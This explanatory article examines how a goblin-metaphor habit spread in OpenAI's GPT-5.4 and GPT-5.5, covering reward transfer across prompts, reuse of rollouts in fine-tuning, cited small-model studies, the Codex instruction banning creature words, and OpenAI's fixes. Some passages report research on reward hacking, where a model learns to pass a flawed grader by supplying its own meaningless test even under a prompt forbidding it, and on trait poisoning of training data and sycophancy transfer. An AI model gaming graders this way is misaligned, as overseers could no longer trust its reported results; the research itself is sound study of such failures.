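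To test whether the style was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by "nearly the same relative proportion" without it. OpenAI concluded that the broader habit probably came from the Nerdy training through transfer, in which a behavior appears in conditions where it was never rewarded. The post's text gives no numbers for this result and doesn't name the model that OpenAI tracked.

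### Equal growth from unequal starting points

The word "relative" is important here. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Let *z* be the score of "goblin" and *S* the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. The probability of "goblin" is then

*p* = e^*z* / (e^*z* + *S*)

and its odds are

*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^*z* / *S*

If training adds the same amount *c* to the score of "goblin" in every context, it adds *c* to the logarithm of the word's odds (its log-odds), which multiplies the odds by e^*c*. A rare word's probability is almost equal to its odds, so its rate also grows by about the same factor in every context.

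The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the point.

| | Rate before | Rate after | Relative rise | Extra goblin answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 0.5% | 5% | tenfold | 4,500 |
| Without it | 0.01% | 0.1% | tenfold | 90 |

Suppose training raises the rate of goblins from 0.5% to 5% of answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01% to about 0.1% without it. The rate with the prompt is then about 50 times the other rate both before and after training. An equal relative rise is therefore compatible with a large difference in absolute rates, such as the 78-fold difference in ChatGPT's traffic. Users without Nerdy would still notice the change, since they would see a goblin in about one answer in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000.

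### How a reward reaches other prompts

The example assumes that training raises the score of "goblin" everywhere, although the reward applies only under one prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known equation to describe how this can happen. For an idealized form of reinforcement learning that moves in very small steps, the log-probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* changes at the rate

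d/dt log π(*y*|*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ Cov[ *r*(*x′*,*y′*), *K* ]

The sum runs over all *N* training prompts *x′*, and *r* is the reward for an answer *y′* to one of them. *K* measures how much a weight update that makes *y′* more likely after *x′* also makes *y* more likely after *x*. The covariance is positive when reinforcing higher-reward answers tends to raise the probability of *y* more than reinforcing lower-reward ones.

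Suppose *x* is the question about the crashing program without the Nerdy prompt, and *y* is the answer with a goblin in the loop. One of the other prompts, *x′*, is the same question preceded by the Nerdy prompt. The model presumably uses many of the same weights to write about goblins in both cases, so *K* is large when *y′*, an answer to *x′*, also mentions a goblin. If such answers get higher rewards under the Nerdy prompt, that prompt's term in the sum is positive, and *y* becomes more likely without being rewarded itself. If each prompt had separate weights, *K* would be zero between prompts and the habit would not spread.

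Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication to test what happens when questions share a wrong answer. For each of 64 questions, their grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. When every question had its own wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5% during training. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, although the ten runs varied widely and their median was 11%. In a version of the model with separate parameters for each question, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

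The share fell so far in the first case because each wrong answer earned a reward on one question but lost out on the other 63, and those losses made it less likely on every question. Training may have put little such pressure on goblin mentions. A correctness score is the same for a right answer with or without a goblin, so ordinary tasks would add roughly zero to the sum. A reward for a businesslike style could well reduce goblin mentions, which might be why they fell in the Efficient and Professional presets, but OpenAI doesn't report how it scored those styles.

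### Does the habit spread equally?

The equation allows the push to vary in strength, since *K* can be large for similar prompts and small for different ones. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that it often does. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, trained two small models to name a rare animal, such as the quoll, as their favorite. The first fragment of the animal's name then became more likely even in text unrelated to animals. They found that most of this shift acted as a constant push toward the name at every position.

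The rise was still larger in contexts that more closely resembled the training examples. The log-probability of the name fragment rose by 9.0 in a context about a feared animal (a factor of roughly 8,100 in probability), by 4.9 inside lists of numbers (roughly 130) and by 2.7 after the words "The capital of France is" (roughly 15).

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on a bad habit in one subject and measured it in others. They plotted the rates on a probit scale, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. For each pair of subjects, the results from different models and training settings fell close to a straight line. A slope of 1 means the habit shifts as far in the new subject as in the original one. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, had slopes of about 1, while unsafe advice often had much lower ones.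 For unsafe advice trained on extreme sports and tested on medical questions, four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, and the fifth had a slope of 0.16.

So an equal shift can occur, but it isn't guaranteed. In ChatGPT's traffic, the habit also seems to have spread unevenly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, an equal shift would have multiplied goblin mentions by about 40 under every preset, as happened under Nerdy. Measured in log-odds, Quirky's increase was only about 58% of Nerdy's, Friendly's 35% and Default's 13%. Kim and Choi found a similar gradient, with the habit stronger in contexts closer to the training. However, Quirky and Friendly may also have had their own rewards that favored creature words.

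These figures are hard to reconcile with the "nearly the same" rise that OpenAI saw during training, and the post doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have tracked only part of a training run, or a different model. Later training could have suppressed goblins in default answers, and the test samples may have differed from the questions that users ask. Whatever the reason, the parallel rise can't describe the whole change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Default's rate grew by 64%, so that growth made up at most 39% of its goblin mentions under GPT-5.4 (0.64 / 1.64). Transfer during that period could have contributed more only if something else lowered the rate at the same time.

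### Training goblins into small models

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test, but they can train the habit into an open model and see where it appears. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* to study why some habits stay with the prompt used in training while others spread. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when no prompt asks for anything else, and that this persona also influences answers given in other roles. In their account, a habit spreads when the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, because training then changes the default too, but it should mostly stay with that prompt when the persona is very different.

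To make the goblin data, the researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 10,000 varied user requests. The system prompt combined the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include a goblin, and they kept only the answers that included one. In one example, a user asks for the current time in Perth and the assistant passes on "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

They then fine-tuned models on these answers under 15 different system prompts, one prompt per model. The prompts included a merchant, a counselor, a homunculus and a string of random characters. They did the same for three other behaviors: sycophancy about arithmetic, short reasoning, and code that cheats by passing only the visible tests. Doing this with two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, produced 120 fine-tuned models.

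For each model, they calculated a gap:

gap = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A large gap means the habit did not spread far. The researchers also measured how far each prompt's persona was from the default before training. To do this, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged its internal activity at the end of the input, and compared the averages.

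The gap tended to be larger when the training prompt's persona was farther from the default. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's abstract says "similarity" where the results measure distance, which reverses the finding. These correlations leave much of the variation unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to compare training prompts, not to predict how far a habit will spread.

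The goblin results differed enormously depending on the training prompt and on what the model had learned before:

| Goblin training | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
| Under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 50.5% | 9.6 |
| Under three other prompts, average | 63.8% | 0.4% | 63.5 |
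| Under the same three prompts, after goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% | 4.8 |

When the researchers trained the small model directly on goblin answers under the sentence from the Nerdy prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so even direct training produced few goblins elsewhere. This fits poorly with OpenAI's account, because OpenAI's reward applied under the Nerdy prompt.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points and OpenAI compared relative rises. A habit can stay local by the first measure and still spread enough to annoy a very large number of users. In the invented example above, the gap after training is 4.9 points out of a possible 5, although both rates rose tenfold. The 0.4% in the table could also be a large relative rise. If the untrained model mentioned goblins in one answer in 10,000, 0.4% would be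 a 40-fold increase, which OpenAI would surely have noticed in ChatGPT. Measured in log-odds, that shift would still be only about 38% of the shift under the training prompt.

### An earlier habit makes a later one spread

For the last two rows of the table, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued that training under one of three other prompts. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

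Much of that drop came from the first stage, which by itself produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. But the second stage raised that rate to 68.0%, and raised the rate under its own training prompt from 40.2% to 72.8%. The odds of a goblin grew about 2.5-fold under the other prompts and fourfold under the training prompt. These increases are closer to the parallel rise OpenAI reported than the ones from training under the same three prompts without a first stage.

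Zhao and colleagues found that the first stage had also moved the other prompts' personas closer to the default, which they think likely explains the wider spread. To test this, they trained the model, when given the sentence from the Nerdy prompt, to answer generic web text as it would by default. This closed over 90% of the distance between the two personas without teaching the model to mention goblins. When they then trained each behavior under that prompt, the gap for cheating on code fell from 18.5 points to about zero, and the gap for sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6. The gap for goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

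In this test, moving the persona closer to the default mattered less for goblins than for the other two behaviors. Under the three later prompts of the two-stage experiment, goblins spread widely only when the model already had the habit.

That fits OpenAI's history fairly well, since the Nerdy reward also built on an existing habit. Reusing a model's outputs as training data could have strengthened that habit between versions. But the comparison is limited by scale, because the first stage put goblins into nearly half of all answers, while ChatGPT's earlier habit was so weak that few people noticed it. Nobody has shown that a habit in one answer in 1,000 would have the same effect on later training.

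Zhao and colleagues also looked for the source of the habit inside the models by replacing a trained model's activity at selected positions in the text with the untrained model's and checking whether the goblins disappeared. In models where the habit had stayed local, replacing the activity at the system prompt removed many of the goblins. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, this had little effect, and the marker that opens every answer mattered instead. Since that marker is the same under all prompts, a habit attached to it can appear under any of them. OpenAI has not published a similar test on its own models, so it is unknown which part of the text ChatGPT's habit was attached to.

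### Imitation and reward

All these goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce goblins that the model has already written. OpenAI also presumably trained on many prompts at once, while each small model trained on only one prompt per stage. Every example in the small models' training contained a goblin, so there were no ordinary answers that might have kept the goblins from spreading to other prompts.

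Zhao and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning experiment, which studied cheating rather than creature metaphors. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that gave full marks to a program that supplied its own meaningless test. The system prompt during training asked for correct code from an expert Python programmer. Before this training, the model never used the trick. Afterward, it used it in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward.

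So behavior that a model learns from a reward under one prompt can appear just as often under others, including one that forbids it. This supports OpenAI's general point, but the training prompt was an ordinary request for good code, far less distinctive than the Nerdy prompt, and every problem mentioned the function that made cheating possible. A similar experiment that rewarded a playful word under the full Nerdy prompt would be a much better comparison.

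### Could something else have raised both rates?

OpenAI's tracking test doesn't quite establish that the Nerdy reward caused the habit to spread. The test compared two sets of answers from a model in training, and anything that affected both sets would have made their rates of creature metaphors rise together. The LessWrong post *the goblins are the paperclips* nevertheless treats it as established that "the reward leaked", and attributes the spread to shared parameters and reused outputs.

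One candidate is a different reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how reinforcement learning changes traits that no reward targets. They use an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which for a trait visible in the answers reduces to

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. A trait becomes more common whenever it tends to occur in the answers that training favors, even if it doesn't affect their reward.

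They tested this with multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every suggestion in a later test where all of them were wrong. In the same way, a reward for friendly or engaging answers could have made goblins more common without the Nerdy prompt, if answers with goblins happened to be more engaging. OpenAI says the Nerdy reward stood out in its audit, but other rewards could still have had smaller preferences for goblins.

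Shared training data could also explain why the habit appeared outside Nerdy mode. If examples with goblins entered training under many prompts, goblin mentions would have become more frequent both with and without Nerdy. An equal relative rise fits this explanation at least as well as it fits transfer, since transfer often weakens as prompts become less similar.

Transfer still has more direct evidence behind it. OpenAI found a reward that favored creature words, and because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, nothing built into it limits the effect to one prompt. It would be surprising if none of the habit had spread this way. To measure how much did, OpenAI could train the same model twice from the same starting point, once with the Nerdy reward and once without, and compare the answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's post reports no such comparison.

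## How did the habit reach GPT-5.5 and Codex?

Transfer between prompts can explain how goblins reached ordinary answers within one model, but the next model had them too. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, five weeks after OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes a second route, through training data, as a loop of five steps:

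1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use model-generated rollouts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
5. The model becomes even more comfortable producing the tic.

When developers reuse a model's rollouts as training data, the data can include the model's habits. Goblin metaphors in those examples remain after the reward that favored them is gone, and developers can train a different model on the same examples.

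### Three rounds of the loop

In an example with invented numbers, goblins initially appear in 0.1% of a model's answers. In each round, reward training makes them four times as common. Developers then build the next set of fine-tuning examples, half from the model's own rollouts and half from other sources, where the rate of goblins stays at 0.1%. Fine-tuning gives the next model the same rate as its examples.

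| Round | Rate at the start | After reward training | In the next set of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.40% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.00% | 0.55% |
| 3 | 0.55% | 2.20% | 1.15% |

In round 1, goblins appear in 0.25% of the new examples, halfway between 0.1% and 0.4%, and round 2 starts from that rate. After reward training in round 3, they appear in 2.2% of answers. If the developers had reused no rollouts, every round would have started from 0.1% and the rate would never have risen above 0.4%.

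More generally, let *p* be the rate at the start of a round, *m* the factor by which reward training multiplies it, *s* the share of examples that are rollouts, and *b* the rate in the other examples. The next round then starts at

*p′* = *s* × *m* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

While goblins are rare, their rate can keep growing from round to round only if *s* × *m* is at least 1. In the table, the product is 2. If only a fifth of the examples were rollouts, the product would be 0.8, and the rate would level off at 0.4% from the same starting point.

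Imitation alone doesn't make goblins more common in this illustration. If the developers remove the reward after round 2, the third model still starts with goblins in 0.55% of its answers, but the fourth starts with about 0.33%, so the habit fades gradually. In practice, developers tend to keep the rollouts they consider best. If whoever selects them slightly prefers answers with goblins, the selection acts like another reward, and the habit can grow at this step too.

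### When an example loses its prompt

The illustration treats all answers alike, but goblins were far more common in Nerdy answers than in others. If developers reuse a Nerdy answer with the Nerdy system prompt attached, the next model learns to associate goblins with that prompt. Without the prompt, the model learns to mention goblins even when nobody has asked for a nerdy style.

A small share of such answers would make goblins much more common in the examples. Under GPT-5.4, Nerdy answers in ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. If one example in 40 were a Nerdy answer without its prompt and the rest were ordinary answers, goblins would be about three times as common in the examples as in ordinary answers (78/40 + 39/40 ≈ 2.9).

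Zhao and colleagues similarly generated goblin answers under one prompt and trained small models to give those answers under other prompts. How far the habit spread depended heavily on the new prompt. OpenAI does not describe which prompts accompanied the rollouts it reused, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 learned from Nerdy answers without their original prompts.

### Goblins in the fine-tuning data

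OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It then identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI must have considered how the words were used as well as how often, since a frog in an answer about amphibians is not a tic.

Even "many" examples could be a tiny share of the data. The SFT part of Dolci, the public collection that Bhalla and colleagues used, has 2.15 million examples. If one in 1,000 mentioned a goblin, a search would find 2,150, including some fantasy stories where a goblin belongs. OpenAI doesn't publish a count or a share, or compare the data with the examples used for earlier models.

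The loop also requires that at least some of these examples came from models that already had the habit, but OpenAI doesn't trace the source of the goblin examples in its post. The search makes it plausible that the habit spread through training data, since GPT-5.5 clearly had goblin examples to imitate, but it can't establish that the Nerdy reward led to those examples.

A simple association between nerds and fantasy in the grader doesn't easily explain the raccoons and pigeons, which aren't fantasy creatures. Like goblins and gremlins, they have a reputation as pests, which makes them useful metaphors for anything that goes wrong. OpenAI's audit of the reward compared only answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", so the Nerdy reward may have favored the other creatures too, or the model may have extended the habit to them by itself.

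### A model without the Nerdy preset

Creature mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset, but rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that preset. This increase, which the Nerdy prompt can't have caused, is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the preset.

The caption of OpenAI's chart does not give the size of the increase over GPT-5.4. How much ordinary answers must have changed depends on which period of GPT-5.4 is the baseline. Suppose again that ChatGPT mentioned goblins 300 times per 100,000 answers while Nerdy was available, with 200 of those mentions in Nerdy answers. Retiring Nerdy would leave about 100. A small increase in mentions in ordinary answers would be enough to exceed 100, but to exceed 300, ordinary answers would have to mention goblins about three times as often as before.

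OpenAI also had little public traffic to measure. It published the chart, which averages over a week, only six days after GPT-5.5's launch. By 28 April, users were joking about goblins online, and some probably asked ChatGPT about them. Reports from OpenAI's staff before the launch avoid this problem, but they are anecdotes rather than counts.

OpenAI doesn't rule out that the Nerdy reward was still in use during part of GPT-5.5's training. That training began before the company had found the cause of the habit, so it had no reason yet to remove the reward. Removing the Nerdy preset from the menu didn't necessarily remove its reward from training, so GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily learn the habit from its fine-tuning data.

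GPT-5.5 could therefore have acquired the habit by imitating examples with creature words, by receiving the Nerdy reward itself, or by inheriting the habit from an earlier model's weights, if OpenAI started from those weights. Preference data could also have contributed. OpenAI does not say how much each cause contributed. In the illustration above, copying ordinary answers could not raise a model's rate above its predecessor's, so a rise over GPT-5.4 suggests that a reward or a biased selection of examples also contributed, or that Nerdy answers entered the data without their prompt.

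OpenAI could narrow down the cause by comparing saved versions of GPT-5.5 from different points in its training. If goblin mentions became frequent during supervised fine-tuning, the training examples would be the most likely cause. If they became frequent only during reinforcement learning, a reward would be more likely. OpenAI tracked mention rates this way to study transfer between prompts, but its post does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effects of other training.

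### Goblins in 5% of the examples

An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues shows that putting goblins in a small part of the training data can be enough to create a strong habit. They altered about 87,000 fine-tuning answers and 13,680 preference pairs, roughly 5% of each dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first on the fine-tuning data and then on the preference data.

To measure the result, the researchers took 500 answers from OLMES, a test suite that focuses on logic and problem solving, and had another language model check them for goblins. They report that "the base model" discussed goblins in 50% of its answers. This probably means the model after both the altered fine-tuning and the altered preference training that followed, because the researchers give the figure as an example of what altering both datasets does. It could also mean the model after the altered fine-tuning alone. It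 can't mean the original Llama model, which wouldn't have mentioned goblins in half of its answers to such questions.

A model that only copied the rate in its examples would mention goblins in about 5% of its answers, so it matters whether the 50% was measured after both stages or after fine-tuning alone. If it was measured after both, preference training probably caused much of the tenfold increase. If it was measured after fine-tuning alone, imitation can amplify a habit tenfold, and the illustration with three rounds greatly understates the effect. The choice of prompts might also have raised the figure. The researchers sometimes drew the prompts for their altered pairs from a single field, such as math or code, and goblins concentrated in math would appear more often in a test suite with many math problems.

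Bhalla and colleagues found that they needed to alter the SFT examples as well as the preference pairs. Using preference pairs alone would have required more aggressive training settings, which damaged the model's general abilities. They explain that preference training can hardly teach a behavior the model almost never produces beforehand. This supports an important part of OpenAI's loop, because SFT examples can make a tic common enough for later training to reinforce.

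However, the experiment used goblins much more heavily than an ordinary dataset with a stray metaphor would. The researchers define the trait as using the word "pervasively", and in a prompt written to evoke it, they ask for three to six goblins per answer, such as "config goblin" and "memory goblins". An answer that OpenAI reused might have contained a single "little goblin". The share of such answers in GPT-5.5's data is unknown, so the 50% can't serve as an estimate for GPT-5.5.

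### The ban in Codex

OpenAI's employees noticed that GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, so the company added a line to the instructions that Codex gives the model before the user's request. The line begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception when the subject is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

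The six named creatures match the tic words in OpenAI's account of the investigation, in the same order, so whoever wrote the line probably already had the results. The line does not name frogs, although "other animals" covers them.

docs.rs' *lha 1.0.2* contains a model file from another coding program, apparently copied from Codex with the product name changed to LHA. Its entry for GPT-5.5 includes the ban four times. Two are in the base instructions, under the rules for final answers and for progress updates. The other two are in a template of the same instructions, which has a blank where the program can insert a personality. A model given either version therefore receives the ban twice. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes both passages from the file OpenAI published, and they match the LHA copy.

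The same copy includes the base instructions for an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which do not contain the ban. That model predates GPT-5.4, which merged OpenAI's coding and general models. GPT-5.3-Codex may have had less of the personality training, and OpenAI may have seen no need for a ban.

The two models' instructions also describe very different characters. GPT-5.3-Codex's describe "a deeply pragmatic, effective software engineer" who avoids fluff. GPT-5.5's describe an agent that is "intelligent, playful, curious, and deeply present", with "wry humor" when appropriate. They also contain a ghost metaphor, in a warning not to answer "an older ghost still lingering in the thread".

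Some of the goblins in Codex's output could have come from its prompt as well as from the new model. GPT-5.5's instructions for Codex resemble the Nerdy prompt in asking for curiosity and playfulness, and trained habits tend to be stronger under prompts similar to the one used in training. OpenAI mentions Codex's possible role only in a joke, when it calls Codex "quite nerdy". It could have tested the prompt's effect by running GPT-5.5 with the older, pragmatic instructions. The published ban is outside the personality section of the prompt, so it applies even if the user selects the pragmatic style that GPT-5.5 also offers.

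OpenAI also used the instructions to control other verbal habits, though those rules drew far less attention than the one about goblins. The instructions tell GPT-5.5 to avoid "coined metaphors" and not to rely on "seam", "cut" or "safe-cut" as filler. They also forbid the model to praise its plan by contrasting it with an obviously worse one.

### How users found the line

OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version on GitHub, so anyone can read the instructions. Folkestad's post, listed in the *'GPT-5.5' directory* on Gwern's website, says Folkestad decided to "poke around" because the agent was open source, and found the ban. By 28 April, several people were quoting the ban. In the comment Engadget reproduces, Ethan Mollick reasoned that companies keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without it.

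Mollick was right about the goblins, but the Codex prompt is long, with detailed rules even for the colors of a web page and the corners of its boxes. A line in such a prompt could easily address a rare annoyance, so the line about creatures is, on its own, weak evidence of how often GPT-5.5 mentioned them.

Gizmodo reported that Barron Roth, the Google employee whose count of unprompted goblins came up earlier, posted what appeared to be a search of chat logs from agents running on GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate agent program. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day. To Gizmodo's reporter, the model seemed to use the word much as a person might use "thingy".

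These agents ran in OpenClaw, so Codex's playful instructions are an unlikely cause of their references to goblins. Roth's logs are therefore useful evidence that the habit belonged to GPT-5.5 itself. But the logs come from one user, and an agent's own instructions could also have encouraged a playful tone.

Nik Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied to Roth that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the ban, without listing the others. As jokes about a "Goblin Mode" spread, some people suspected that OpenAI was seeking attention, but Pash denied that it was a marketing gimmick. His denial is credible because users had complained about goblins in GPT-5.4 before the ban became known.

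Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked about Codex having "a ChatGPT moment", then corrected this to "a goblin moment". The article dates both the joke and OpenAI's explanation to Monday, but OpenAI's post is dated Wednesday, 29 April. So the company published its full account a day or so after the ban had become a meme.

The post also includes a picture of an exchange in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn in ASCII art, a drawing made of typed characters. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes the result as looking more like a goblin. This is weak evidence of the habit, because a badly drawn unicorn can look like a goblin by accident.

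### Removing the ban

OpenAI ended its account of the fixes with a command for users who wanted the creature metaphors back. The command extracts GPT-5.5's base instructions from the list of models that Codex stores on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", in capital or small letters, and saves the rest in a temporary file. It then starts Codex with GPT-5.5 and the edited instructions.

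Each copy of the ban is on its own line, so the command removes both and leaves the other rules in place, including the instruction to be playful and the one against coined metaphors. The command does not change the model's weights, so any goblins that return after a user runs it come from what GPT-5.5 had already learned, combined with the remaining instructions.

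## Did the fixes work?

OpenAI took four measures against the creature metaphors, and they act on different parts of the system.

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy preset | The prompt in front of some ChatGPT conversations | The model's weights |
| Removing the reward that favored creature words | Later reinforcement learning | Habits the model already has, and goblins in training examples |
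| Filtering training data that contained creature words | Later training on that data | Habits with another source |
| Banning creatures in Codex's instructions | The prompt in Codex | The model's weights, and every other product |

OpenAI attributes the drop in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking to the retirement of Nerdy, which is convincing because Nerdy produced such a large share of them. But the retirement only removed a prompt, so a former Nerdy user who pasted similar wording into ChatGPT's custom instructions would probably have seen many of the mentions return.

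Removing the reward stops training from making goblins more common, but it doesn't make them rarer. In the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, a reward of zero leaves the odds of an answer unchanged. Making goblins rarer would require a penalty. With β at 0.05, subtracting 0.1 points from every answer with a goblin would multiply the odds of such answers by e⁻² ≈ 0.14 and reduce a rate of 7% to about 1%. OpenAI reports removing the reward but does not mention adding a penalty.

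The filter can reverse earlier growth. The invented example of the feedback loop ended with goblins in 1.15% of the examples for a fourth model, and reward training made them four times as common in each round. Suppose a filter now removes 90% of the examples that mention goblins:

| Fix before the fourth round | Rate at the start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15% | 4.6% |
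| Reward removed | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| Examples filtered | 0.12% | 0.46% |
| Both | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The example assumes that a model learns how often to mention goblins only from its fine-tuning examples. If OpenAI builds a new model on an older one's weights, the new model could keep some of the habit despite the filter. OpenAI also doesn't explain how its filter treats a fantasy story or a question about pigeons, where the creatures belong. Its stated aim is only to make goblins "less likely to over-appear".

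None of these three measures could help GPT-5.5 immediately, because it had no Nerdy preset and was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI could have trained it further on corrected data, but that would have taken longer than adding a line to the prompt, which takes effect with the next request.

The line applied only in Codex, and OpenAI mentions no equivalent for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published with that model's August update, the new versions were to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT from 6 August. So a GPT-5.5 model was still answering ChatGPT users more than three months after OpenAI had explained the creature metaphors.

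### How well does a written ban work?

OpenAI has not published how often GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures in Codex with and without the ban. Zhao and colleagues included the ban's exact wording among the prompts they used to test their goblin-trained models, but they report only an average over all the prompts. For the Qwen3-4B model trained as "a helpful assistant", the average across more than 15 prompts was 39.4%. If the ban had stopped every goblin mention, the other prompts would have averaged about 42%, which is also plausible, so the published average doesn't show whether the ban worked.

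The effect of a prohibition varied widely in two of their other experiments. In the first, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse lowered acceptance to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the untrained model given the same prompt. The instruction therefore suppressed most of the trained behavior but did not fully restore the original behavior. In the second, the programming experiment described earlier, a prompt telling the model not to exploit the reward didn't help at all.

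The Codex ban probably works better than the prompt against cheating. The ban lists the words to avoid, while a model told not to exploit a reward has to recognize which programs count as exploiting it. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable than a small open model and presumably follows instructions more reliably. Still, OpenAI put the ban in the instructions twice, which suggests it did not expect one mention to be enough.

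Even if a model followed the ban perfectly, its answers might not satisfy a reader tired of forced whimsy. Wu and colleagues caution that lists of banned words can change a model's surface vocabulary without changing its judgments. An answer about a crashing program could comply with the ban by blaming "a little thief in your loop," but that phrase is no more useful than a goblin metaphor.

### After GPT-5.5

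GPT-5.6, whose first versions came out in July 2026, is the earliest model that could have been trained with the fixes from the start. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published a count of creature words for it or for any later model up to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's chart of goblin mentions in production ends with GPT-5.5. This is a serious gap, because the effect of the fixes could only show up in later models.

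Some indirect evidence suggests that later models mentioned goblins less often. Wu and colleagues' review of verbal tics, which covers material up to 1 October 2026, discusses complaints about OpenAI's newer models without mentioning goblins. One user found GPT-6 Astra's wording denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models, and a Chinese reviewer found that it repeated explanations in a popular-science text. If Astra had used goblins as freely as GPT-5.4 did, someone would probably have complained, and the review would have been a natural place to record it. But Wu and colleagues chose their sources by hand, and they write that there are few comparable measurements of the newest models.

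Another clue comes from *Integrate with Codex*, a guide by the Chinese company DeepSeek to running its models inside Codex. The guide contains a long set of instructions apparently adapted from OpenAI's instructions for Codex. They don't ban goblins or other creatures, but they keep the rule against praising a plan by contrasting it with a worse one, which was next to the creature ban in GPT-5.5's instructions. They still describe the agent's personality as "curious", but no longer include the words "playful" and "wry humor".

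OpenAI had probably already dropped the ban from the version of the prompt that DeepSeek copied. DeepSeek might have deleted the ban itself, since its models never had OpenAI's Nerdy training, but that seems unlikely because it kept a first sentence that describes the agent as "based on GPT-5", which is false for a DeepSeek model. If OpenAI did drop the ban, its staff may have found that a newer model no longer needed it, or they may have shortened the prompt for other reasons. The guide doesn't identify which OpenAI model the instructions were written for.

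Outsiders could settle much of this with an inexpensive test. Parts of the Nerdy prompt are public, so a developer could use them as the system prompt for a few hundred ordinary questions to GPT-5.6 or a later model, then search the answers for creatures. If the model mentions creatures in 1% of answers, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. Detecting a rate of 0.1% with no system prompt would take about 3,000 answers for the same chance.

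### Could OpenAI have kept Nerdy?

OpenAI dealt with the Nerdy reward by giving up both the reward and the personality. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that lets a model learn a habit under one prompt while protecting its behavior elsewhere. During training, they compare the model's word probabilities with those of the original model when neither has a system prompt, and add a penalty for any difference:

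total loss = loss on the goblin examples + divergence from the original model with no system prompt

A variant called replay adds the original model's answers, generated without a system prompt, to the training data. The researchers tested both versions on models they had trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the prompt from which the habit had spread widely.

| Model | Method | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
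|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No protection | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No protection | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

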